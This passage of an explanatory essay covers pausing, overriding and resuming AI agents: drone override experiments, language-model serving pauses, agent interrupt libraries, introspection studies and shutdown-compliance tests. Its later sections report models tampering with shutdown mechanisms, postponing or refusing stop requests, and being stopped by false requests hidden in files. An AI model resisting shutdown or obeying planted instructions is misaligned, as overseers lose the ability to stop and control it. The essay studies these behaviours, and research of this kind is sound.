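Finnveden is mainly concerned with whether AI systems can trust what people tell them. People control what these systems see and remember, which gives the systems good reason for doubt, and each made-up situation adds to it. If a developer later offers a model something in return for evidence that its goals differ from the developer's, the model may think the offer is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns Finnveden's proposals into rules that a company could adopt. The company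 would reserve a pair of tags for statements it wants the model to trust, and would not intentionally lie between them, with narrow exceptions for training and testing. It would also record the situations in which it had deceived a model, and intend to compensate the model for any resulting harm. Under these rules, the company could still run tests in false surroundings and, it seems, simulated interruptions, provided that nobody used the tags to tell the agent that its surroundings were real.

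An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may also take risks it would avoid in reality, and its suspicion may be wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, warns that training environments can be hard to tell from real use. It asks Claude to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and as if the consequences may be real.

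Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude but is still working out how to balance this against testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to test for real. It takes an open approach to pausing Claude. If people with authority over Claude want to pause it, Claude may say that it disagrees, but should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent the pause. An agent that reliably behaved this way would accept an interruption it knew about, so it would not need a false history.

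## A drone policy that is overridden and then resumes

An agent that accepts an override must then resume from a position it did not choose. Conrad and colleagues at Cranfield University in England studied this return of control in a simulated drone. Earlier safety research had concentrated on when to take control away from an automatic system and how to do so safely. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a trusted backup takes over from an untrusted controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) later added a rule for switching back.

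### What the drone has to remember

The drone flies at constant speed across a square 20 metres wide and chooses only how sharply to turn. Ten other aircraft move about the square and sometimes change direction at random. The drone detects at most the three nearest, and it receives their new positions only every two to six steps of a tenth of a second each. It sees its destination for five steps and then loses sight of it for forty, during which it flies 6 metres.

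A policy that used only the current observation would usually be unable to determine where to go. Conrad and colleagues trained one, and it reached the destination in about 10 per cent of flights with three other aircraft. A policy with a recurrent memory had a success rate above 75 per cent at every stage of a training course that ended with ten other aircraft.

A recurrent memory is a list of numbers that a neural network carries from one step to the next:

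new memory = F(old memory, new observation),

where F is a function learned in training. The policy reads its next action from the new memory. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as such networks learn, their memories come to reflect what an ideal observer would infer about the hidden parts of the world, provided those parts matter for the task. From the drone's memory, Conrad and colleagues could estimate its position and its distance to the nearest aircraft, both now and, less accurately, thirty steps earlier.

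During an override, F keeps running and the policy keeps proposing turns, but the drone carries out the supervisor's turns instead. The observations are real and include the turns the drone has just made. But they result from manoeuvres the policy might never choose, so the network has to summarise unfamiliar sequences. The drone can turn 6 degrees per step, so a 20-step override can turn it by 120 degrees. A destination that was straight ahead when the drone last saw it may now be behind and to one side, and the memory is right only if the network has tracked the whole turn.

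Control engineers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Suppose an autopilot adds up each second how many metres the aircraft is below its target height, and climbs harder as the sum grows. If a pilot takes over and holds the aircraft 10 metres low for 20 seconds, the sum grows by 200, and the autopilot climbs much too hard when it regains control. One remedy is to set the sum at handback so that the autopilot's first command matches the pilot's last. Engineers call a switch without a jump in the command "bumpless transfer", and *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrates one between two automatic controllers. An engineer can correct the autopilot's sum because it is a single number with a known meaning, but nobody knows what values to give the two sets of 64 numbers that make up the drone's memory.

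### Matched pairs of flights

Conrad and colleagues simulated each flight twice, with the same starting conditions and random numbers. In one run, the policy steered throughout. In the other, a supervisor took over at step 100 or 140, for 10 or 20 steps. They ran 500 pairs for each condition. The definition of an unnoticed pause also relies on comparing an interrupted run with an uninterrupted one.

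One supervisor knew the true position of every aircraft and steered safely toward the destination. Another only turned away from the nearest aircraft. A third flew straight on, as a drone might after losing its radio link. A hostile one steered away from the destination and toward other aircraft, stopping just short of an immediate collision. To avoid blaming the policy for a supervisor's bad flying, the researchers left out pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback.

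The main measure is the share of pairs in which the undisturbed flight succeeds and the overridden one fails. With the hostile supervisor, it was 25 per cent for overrides of 10 steps and 30 per cent for overrides of 20. Overrides that flew the drone straight on for 20 steps gave 23 per cent. The well-informed supervisor did the least harm, but even helpful overrides turned some successes into failures. An override can therefore be safe in itself and still leave the policy unable to finish the flight.

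This measure counts only changes for the worse. Suppose each flight in a pair had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the other. Then

0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent

of pairs would count as failures caused by the override. In another 16 per cent, the overridden flight would succeed where the undisturbed one failed, so the override would have done no harm on balance. Any change of course in heavy traffic leads to different encounters, so some of the reported failures are probably bad luck.

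Comparisons between kinds of override are more informative. One override of 20 steps caused failures in 48 per cent of pairs, two of 10 steps in 37 per cent, and four of 5 steps in about 30 per cent. Three overrides of 10 steps, 30 steps in total, caused fewer failures than one of 20. Conrad and colleagues think the policy can partly repair its memory between overrides. But it can also correct its course between them, so this test does not separate the effects of changed memory from those of changed position.

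### Giving one flight another's memory

To separate the effect of the changed memory from the effect of being moved off course, the researchers replayed the undisturbed flight up to the point where the supervisor had returned control in the overridden flight. They then replaced the drone's memory with the one from the overridden flight, keeping its position, the traffic and the current observation the same. This raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6 per cent.

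An accurate memory could also produce this result, so the result is weaker evidence of a damaged memory than it may seem. If the supervisor turned the drone 90 degrees to the right, a correct memory would place the destination to the left. The drone never made that turn in the undisturbed flight, so the same memory would send it the wrong way there.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, made a similar exchange with simulated robot arms. The arm had to return a block to the tray it came from. Both trays were empty by then, so the arm could identify the right one only from its memory. As a control, they replaced the arm's memory with a reconstruction of it, and the arm succeeded in 95 of 96 trials. When they used a memory from a trial with the other tray instead, the arm went to that other tray in all 96 trials. Replacing the memory therefore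 did almost no harm unless the content was wrong.

Conrad and colleagues have other evidence that overrides degrade the drone's memory. The estimates they made from that memory were less accurate after an override, especially estimates of past events, which the drone cannot recover from new observations. The flight failed in 54 per cent of pairs in the quarter with the largest loss of accuracy, compared with 39 per cent in the quarter with the smallest. The link between lost accuracy and failure remained after they controlled for the drone's displacement, its heading and the nearest aircraft.

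When the researchers fed the same observations to the memories from both flights, the difference between the memories steadily shrank. In actual flight it shrank much more slowly. The effect lasts because a different memory leads to a different turn, which takes the drone somewhere else, and what it observes there keeps the two memories different.

### Resetting, masking and freezing

The researchers tried three simple remedies. Resetting the memory at handback made collisions more frequent. The reset removes the effects of the override, but also everything the policy had stored about the traffic and the destination. The drone may then fly for up to forty steps before it observes the destination again. Masking, which blanks out the observations during the override, did not reliably help. Neither did freezing, which repeats the last observation from before the override until handback.

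Freezing is the closest of the three to a breakpoint, because the policy's observation stops updating when the override begins. But the memory keeps updating, as F runs up to 20 times on the same observation, as if the drone and the traffic were standing still. In those 20 steps another aircraft flies 1 metre and the drone flies 3, so the distance between them can change by as much as 4 metres. They collide if their centres come within 0.3 metres of each other. A normal observation also includes the age of each aircraft's position, but a frozen copy would repeat the old age and so understate how stale the position was. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *LNN-Fly* that stale observations can lead directly to collisions when a drone flies among obstacles.

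Saving the memory itself at the start of the override and restoring it at handback would be even closer to a breakpoint. Conrad and colleagues did not test this, but Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with an arm that swaps two identical blocks among three trays. They wiped the arm's memory partway through and let it continue for 30 or 90 commands. It then completed 6 of 36 trials, compared with 26 when undisturbed. When they restored one small part of the old memory after those commands, it completed 20, as many as when they rebuilt the whole memory.

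The restored part was still useful because blocks stay where the arm leaves them, and new observations had already refilled the rest. But a drone's saved memory goes out of date as the drone flies. After 20 steps, it could be wrong by 120 degrees about the direction of the destination and by 4 metres about the nearest aircraft. A debugger can correctly restore a program's exact state, but restoring the drone's memory exactly would give the policy false information.

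### Telling the policy about the override

Conrad and colleagues' own solution is to give the policy, at each step, the turn it last proposed and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn and 0 if not. The flag does not indicate which supervisor intervened or why. Like the identifier that prompts a restored virtual machine to renew its random numbers, it marks a point after which old information should be used with care.

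They built three versions of the policy:

- The dual-feature version processes the flight observations and the override information separately, then feeds both into one memory.
- The dual-memory version gives each its own memory and combines them only to choose a turn.
- The gated version uses the override information to scale and shift the flight features before they enter the memory. With a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.1, a feature of 0.6 enters as 0.4.

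| Test | Outcome | Ordinary recurrent policy | Policies with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides | Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled overrides | Failures caused by the override | 23% | 7–14% |
| Supervisor may step in when an aircraft is near | Failures caused by the override | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator | Failures caused by the override | 65% | 21–25% |

In the best case, collisions after handback fell by 74 per cent and failures caused by the override fell by 69 per cent, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights. The ordinary policy had trained with the same overrides, so familiarity with them doesn't explain the gain. General skill might explain some of it, because in the earlier calculation with independent flights, a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would lose 9 per cent of pairs instead of 16.

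The dual-memory version was the weakest. When the supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 metres, the dual-memory version failed in about 47 per cent of pairs, hardly better than the ordinary policy, while the dual-feature version failed in 24 per cent. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the dual-memory version uses the override information too late, after the memory of the flight has formed. The test with a human had only one operator and forty flights per version, and the researchers recommend more training runs and more realistic simulations.

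A supervisor can hand back control in another way if the robot follows written instructions. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising model can take over a robot arm, for example to guide its gripper to a vegetable peeler. When the model returns control, it repeats the instruction for the current part of the task, and soon afterwards it checks whether the robot is making progress.

### Whether the policy learns to avoid overrides

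The drone's flag is an input and carries no reward or penalty. The researchers also left the overridden steps out of the policy update by setting their advantage to zero. Advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. If they had included those steps, a skilful rescue would have reinforced whatever turn the policy proposed at the time.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does the opposite. Its agent gets a reward of −1 for the action just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other action, so it learns to prevent interventions. This is reasonable if people intervene only to correct mistakes. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to brake hard. But in the experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, the simulated landing craft that stayed away from the ground had learned by this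 method.

An agent can therefore be told that somebody overrode it without being rewarded for preventing the next override. The study did not test whether the drone would nevertheless learn to avoid overrides. In training, each override began at a random step between 20 and 200, wherever the drone was, so the policy could avoid it only by ending the flight before that step.

Leaving out the overridden steps would not by itself prevent avoidance, for the same reason as with A2C and the off switch: the steps before an override still count. With the study's settings, an unexpected loss ten steps after an action counts toward that action's advantage at

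(0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰ = 0.54

of its size. If overrides were common in one part of the square and cost the drone reward, the policy could learn to fly around that part.

A drone could avoid the supervisor that steps in at 2 metres by keeping its distance from other aircraft, but the researchers used that supervisor only after training, so the drone had no chance to learn to avoid it. Even if they had trained with it, a drone that kept its distance might only have learned to fly safely. A clearer test would override the drone at a harmless spot on the direct route and count how often it detours around that spot.

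An agent may also come to rely on overrides. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, most of them with an automatic safety system that replaced dangerous actions. In one spacecraft-docking task, agents trained using PPO without a penalty for overrides succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the safety system on and 34 per cent with it off. With a small penalty for each override, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent. In a three-dimensional version of the task, the penalized agents did about equally well with the system on or off. Leaving out the penalty gives an agent one less reason to avoid the supervisor, but it can also let the agent depend on the supervisor's corrections.

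A success rate alone can hide this dependence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording which parts of a task the robot did alone, which parts a person did, and what the robot proposed while the person was acting. It counts a task as assisted if a person intervened at any point, even if the robot finished it alone.

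## Language-model agents: pauses between tokens and announced shutdowns

An overridden drone's memory goes out of date because the drone and the traffic keep moving, but a pause in the middle of an answer doesn't make a language model's input out of date. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its only input is the text so far. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software, which runs the model for its users, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software waits an hour before the next step, the text is still the same, so the model computes the same probabilities.

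### Pausing between tokens

The software stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. The cache is part of the program state, along with the text and the state of the random number generator that helps pick tokens. But the software can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text. Nobody could rebuild an ordinary program's memory from its output this way.

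*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) considers how a model could estimate how much time has passed. When a new message arrives, the model might infer how long it has waited from the message's length or any dates in it. While writing, it receives no new input, but it could estimate the time by counting its own tokens if it knew its speed. At 50 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens take a minute. If an operator paused the model for an hour halfway through, its estimate would still be a minute, because the token count, like QEMU's instruction-counting clock, does not advance during a pause.

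vLLM, a free program for serving language models, has a pause command with three modes, which vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes. One mode ends all unfinished answers and returns what the model has written so far. Another lets the running answers finish first. The third, called "keep", freezes each answer where it is and continues it when the operator resumes the server.

The test script in vLLM's *Pause Resume* prompts a small model to write a story about a dragon, pauses the server for three seconds after about five tokens, and resumes it. The test passes if the client measures a gap of at least 2.7 seconds at that point. One version also checks that the story reaches its full 30 tokens. Neither version checks whether the pause changed the story.

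The command exists mainly for training systems that replace a model's weights partway through an answer, as an earlier section described. But vLLM can also pause answers without this command. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the server deletes the caches of some requests when it runs short of memory, and by default recomputes them when there is room again. A model on a busy server may therefore stop and restart for reasons unrelated to inspection, so even if it could detect a pause, the pause would be weak evidence of what its operators were doing.

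### Recomputing and rounding

A rebuilt cache can differ slightly from the original. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 0.04 to 10.0 four times. Each addition gives 10.04, which the machine rounds back to 10.0, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and then

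10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16,

which it rounds to 10.2. If this sum is the score of one candidate token and another candidate scores 10.1, the order of the additions decides which token the model writes. All the text that follows may then be different.

Graphics processors add numbers in a different order when they process a whole text at once than when they process it token by token. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the effect on a model with 14 billion parameters that answered 200 science questions. Partway through each answer, Lorup let the model continue once from the saved cache and once from a cache rebuilt from the same tokens. With 16-bit numbers, a common choice for speed, 166 of the 200 continuations differed. Twenty answers switched between right and wrong, but in both directions, so overall accuracy differed by only one percentage point. With 32-bit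 numbers, no continuations differed.

Lorup also swapped the two caches in 67 cases where the continuations had differed. Each time, the model wrote the continuation that matched the cache it was given. A saved cache can therefore serve as a snapshot in a way that the text alone cannot.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found even more differences when they compared answers written with and without a cache. With 16-bit numbers, all the pairs differed, even when the software always picked the most likely token. But their version without a cache recomputed the whole text at every step, a far larger change than rebuilding the cache once after a pause.

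Saving the cache does not always reproduce the original answer either. A server processes several requests together, and the size and makeup of the group can affect the order of the additions. After a pause, a request may be in a different group. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), resuming from a saved cache reproduced the chosen token's probability to the last bit in 61 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up. Rebuilding the cache from the text did so in at most 6 per cent. The differences disappeared with GPU routines whose results don't depend on the grouping. vLLM offers such routines as a test feature, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* warns that they may slow the server.

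By the strict definition, a pause counts as noticed if a rounding difference leads the model to write a different sentence afterwards. But that sentence contains no evidence of the pause, and the model has no record of the one it would otherwise have written. The model is in the same position as a restored program that draws a new random number.

Some experimental models carry information that is not in the text. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that processes each token it has written together with internal results from the token before. Feeding the text back in the usual way doesn't restore these results. The software can recover them by repeating the whole computation one token at a time, which is slow, or approximate them with a few faster passes. After three passes, the most likely next token was the same as in the slow computation at 99.88 per cent of positions.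 An operator who wants to resume such a model exactly has to save its internal state as well as its text.

### What an agent can find in its transcript

A language-model agent is a model combined with a program that carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program adds each result to the agent's transcript, and these results can reveal a pause.

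Suppose an agent is repairing a website, and an operator pauses it from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. During the pause, a colleague changes a file the agent had read, and the website ends the agent's login session. When the agent resumes, its next command prints the time. All of these inputs would have been different without the pause, and the operator can hide the pause only by also freezing the website and the clock.

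The transcript may also contain an explicit notice. With Strands Agents, a library for building agents, a developer can make an agent ask a person for permission before deleting files. If the person refuses, Strands Agents' *Interrupts* shows how to cancel the action with a message such as "User denied permission to delete files".

Developers usually want an agent to account for a long pause. If a flight cost $200 before the pause and costs $240 afterwards, an agent that relies on its transcript will give its user the wrong price. LangChain, the company behind the agent library LangGraph, therefore advises developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long interrupt, before the agent changes anything.

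Models do not reliably account for the time that passes between messages on their own. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with time gaps between messages. The models had to decide whether to call a tool again or rely on an earlier result. They often relied on results that were too old, or called the tool again when the earlier result was still good.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) gave agents a clock tool and resumed old conversations with requests whose answers depended on the date. Four reasoning models called the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the request did not include the date, and in 30 of 168 when it did. A fifth model called it in only one of 42 responses when the request did not include the date. The four models evidently used the clock mostly when they needed the date, but a resumed agent doesn't always get a request that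 makes this need obvious, and one halfway through a repair may have no reason to check the time.

### Interrupts that run a step twice

LangGraph and Strands Agents both have an interrupt feature that stops the agent so a person can approve an action or supply information. It resembles a breakpoint, but the agent may repeat some of its work when it resumes.

In LangGraph, a developer divides the agent's work into steps called nodes. When the code in a node calls for an interrupt, LangGraph saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for a person to answer. It then runs the whole node again from its first line. This time the call returns the person's answer and the code continues.

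Anything the node did before the interrupt therefore happens twice. If it sent an email and then requested approval, it sends the email again. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node, or to make them safe to repeat. Marking an invoice as paid twice does no harm, but adding $50 to an account twice leaves the balance $50 too high. If a node gets a plan from the language model and then requests a person's approval, the model may write a different plan on the second run, and the approval then applies to a plan the person has not read.

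Loops make the repetition worse. If a node keeps asking until it gets a valid date, the first resumption replays one round, the second replays two, and so on. LangGraph can also apply an answer to the wrong question when a node asks several, because it matches answers to questions by order. Suppose a node asks whether to make a backup and then whether to delete the original. If the second run skips the backup question, a "yes" to the backup counts as a "yes" to the deletion.

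In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony reported duplicate log lines at every resumption and asked how a node could detect that it was resuming. Another user replied that there was no supported way. LangGraph has an internal flag for this, but it also switches on when the library retries a failed step. The user recommended splitting the node in two or recording in the agent's saved state that the work was already done. This is the reverse of the problem that malicious software poses for a debugger, because here the program's own developers want it to detect the pause.

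Strands Agents stops the agent before or during a tool call to put a question to a person, then reruns the code that raised the interrupt with the person's answer. If the agent had started several tools at once, those that did not raise an interrupt run to completion, so the agent's other actions may take effect while the person is still deciding about the interrupted one.

| Method | Where it stops | What runs again |
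|---|---|---|
| Debugger breakpoint | At a chosen instruction | Nothing |
| vLLM's "keep" mode | Between tokens | Nothing, if the server keeps the cache |
| LangGraph interrupt | Inside a node | The node, from its first line |
| LangGraph static interrupt | Before or after a node | Nothing |
| Strands Agents interrupt | Before or inside a tool | The code that asked the question |

LangChain recommends static interrupts for debugging and calls them breakpoints. They are the closest match in LangGraph to a breakpoint that a program does not notice, because they stop the agent between nodes and leave no half-finished node to repeat. But a developer has to choose the stopping points in advance, and the agent cannot stop in the middle of a node.

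These features all depend on a stopping place in the agent's code. Golem, a platform for running agents, also lets an operator stop an agent from outside. Golem's *Interrupting and Resuming an Agent* describes a command that immediately halts a running agent and preserves its state. Calls to the agent wait in a queue until somebody resumes it. The command suits a misbehaving agent because it doesn't rely on the agent's code to stop it.

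### Edits made during a pause

A programmer at a breakpoint can change a variable before resuming the program. Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and some models can detect the change.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey used a method called concept injection. To find the numbers that correspond to capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on an ordinary text from its activations on a text in capitals. Lindsey then told the model that somebody might inject "thoughts" into it, added the difference to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes recognised that a concept had been injected and named it. Some of their descriptions, such as the remark that the concept stood out unnaturally, may have been embellishment.

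*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a replication with two of the largest open models, suggests that a model can detect an injection without knowing which concept was injected. The models often made up an answer, and the most common wrong guess of both was "apple". The paper attributes their correct answers to the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the concept whether or not it has detected anything.

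These experiments may understate what models can learn to detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who gave models a little extra training. Their best model detected injections with 95.5 per cent accuracy and named 71.2 per cent of concepts not used in training, with no false alarms.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of an operator who edits a paused model. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked the model whether it had noticed. It normally denied that anything had happened, although its internal activations contained clear signs of the injection. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms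 rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Pausing a model and only reading its cache doesn't change the cached values, so the model has nothing to detect. If an operator edits the cache, the model may detect the edit, and whether it reports the edit can depend on the text in its context.

### Requests to shut down

An agent can expect a pause even if the pause leaves no trace. Language models learn from text that includes discussions of off switches and of AI systems that resist them. They may also learn from their instructions that an operator can stop them. Yudkowsky's objection about foresight therefore applies to them directly.

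Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish showed that some leading models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task, as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) note in *ShutdownMod*. The models may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to the task, or they may have some tendency to keep themselves running. Cancelling the task should remove the resistance in the first case but not in the second.

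Biyani and colleagues tested responses to shutdown requests on a much larger scale. They took a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway through, added a request to stop and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the digital signature that proves the request comes from the trusted operator. They counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or simply carried on with the task.

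The requests came in six versions:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a stop to free computing resources for a production failure
- a shutdown signal telling the agent to end this instance of itself
- a notice that the team had cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget, with an order to stop

The recordings came from three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of software repairs, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-chat of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks or sessions from each, ten points in every recording and seven models, which gives

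3 × 50 × 6 × 10 × 7 = 63,000 tests.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, reached 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

Biyani and colleagues also ran an earlier version of the test, without a trusted operator or a signature. In a separate test, they hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore such requests, because otherwise anyone who can edit a file could shut it down.

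| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Without signature check | Stopped for a hidden false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with false ones. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution about an unsigned message. But on SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had run a check showing that the signature was valid.

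### Self-preservation or an unfinished task

Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant responses by stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent called the request suspicious and 22 per cent said the task came first. On SWE-bench, 12 per cent said the task came first and 14 per cent cited finishing work that was nearly done, while about half gave no reason. A wish to keep running is not among the main categories. But Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

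The timing of the request gives some support to the task-based explanation. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent for requests near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent for those near the end, and more of the later responses mentioned that the work was almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate instead fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it called fewer of the late requests suspicious.

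Non-compliance also varied with the wording of the request. The notice that the team had cancelled the task produced the least in all three collections, as the task explanation predicts. However, it was also the only one of the six requests that did not order the agent to stop, so a model concerned for its own survival would have had little reason to resist it. On SWE-chat, the plain instruction to stop produced the most non-compliance, although it does not mention ending the agent. On Terminal-Bench, the order to end this instance produced the most, at 6.4 per cent, just ahead of the production failure at 6.1. If self-preservation were the main cause, that order should have produced clearly more non-compliance than the others.

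Some of the non-compliance looks like misunderstanding. Kimi treated its token-budget warning as a reason to hurry and tried to apply its repair before the budget ran out. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop and didn't ask for a delay, but selected the option to postpone.

These results favour unfinished work and doubts about the sender as explanations for resistance, but the agents' goals all came from their instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

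The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, their average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 once it was included. They gave a separate set of real transcripts a similar score, 0.81, so they did not rate the SWE-chat tests as unusually artificial. They scored the two benchmarks above 0.9 even before the shutdown request.

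*ShutdownMod* measures what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. In the small world with the off switch, this would be like watching the agent only once it is in the interruption cell, although the interesting question is whether it takes the detour over the button. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as fully compliant. To test for this, Biyani and colleagues suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when the request comes, for example by putting the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach, as Schlatter and colleagues did.

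### Stopping the agent from outside

A shutdown request works only if the agent cooperates, but an operator can pause the server without the agent's cooperation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends controls of this second kind, which stop or override an agent from outside its reasoning and use system-level privileges so that the agent cannot tamper with them. The Consensus also recommends that operators be able to slow, pause, isolate or redirect an agent before they resort to shutting it down.

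Several companies and governments have adopted similar rules, according to the same document. Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the functions a user needs to close a program. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running an agent's kill switch on a separate layer the agent cannot alter.

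Halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so the Consensus makes whoever controls the agent's surroundings responsible for reversing its effects where necessary. Halting an agent also doesn't stop the work it has passed to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) therefore recommends tracking every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can stop them all. It also calls for safe ways to resume an agent if the interruption proves unnecessary. Resuming a group is harder than resuming one program from a breakpoint, because an agent that missed the stop may have kept working while the others were paused.

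An outside stop works only if somebody decides to use it, and an agent that expects to be stopped can try to influence that decision. Developers can instead train a model to accept interruptions it knows about. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, described earlier, takes this approach, which does not depend on keeping the model unaware of shutdown. It is hard to tell whether the training has worked, because a model that was only waiting for a better opportunity to resist could give the same answers in a test.

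The results for Anthropic's Fable 5 fit the constitution's condition that the people who want the pause have authority over the model. It almost always stopped when it could check a signature. When it could not, it carried on in 23 per cent of the tests on Terminal-Bench, and it stopped for only one of the 32 hidden requests. Biyani and colleagues did not study how the models were trained, so their results can't show whether the constitution produced this pattern.
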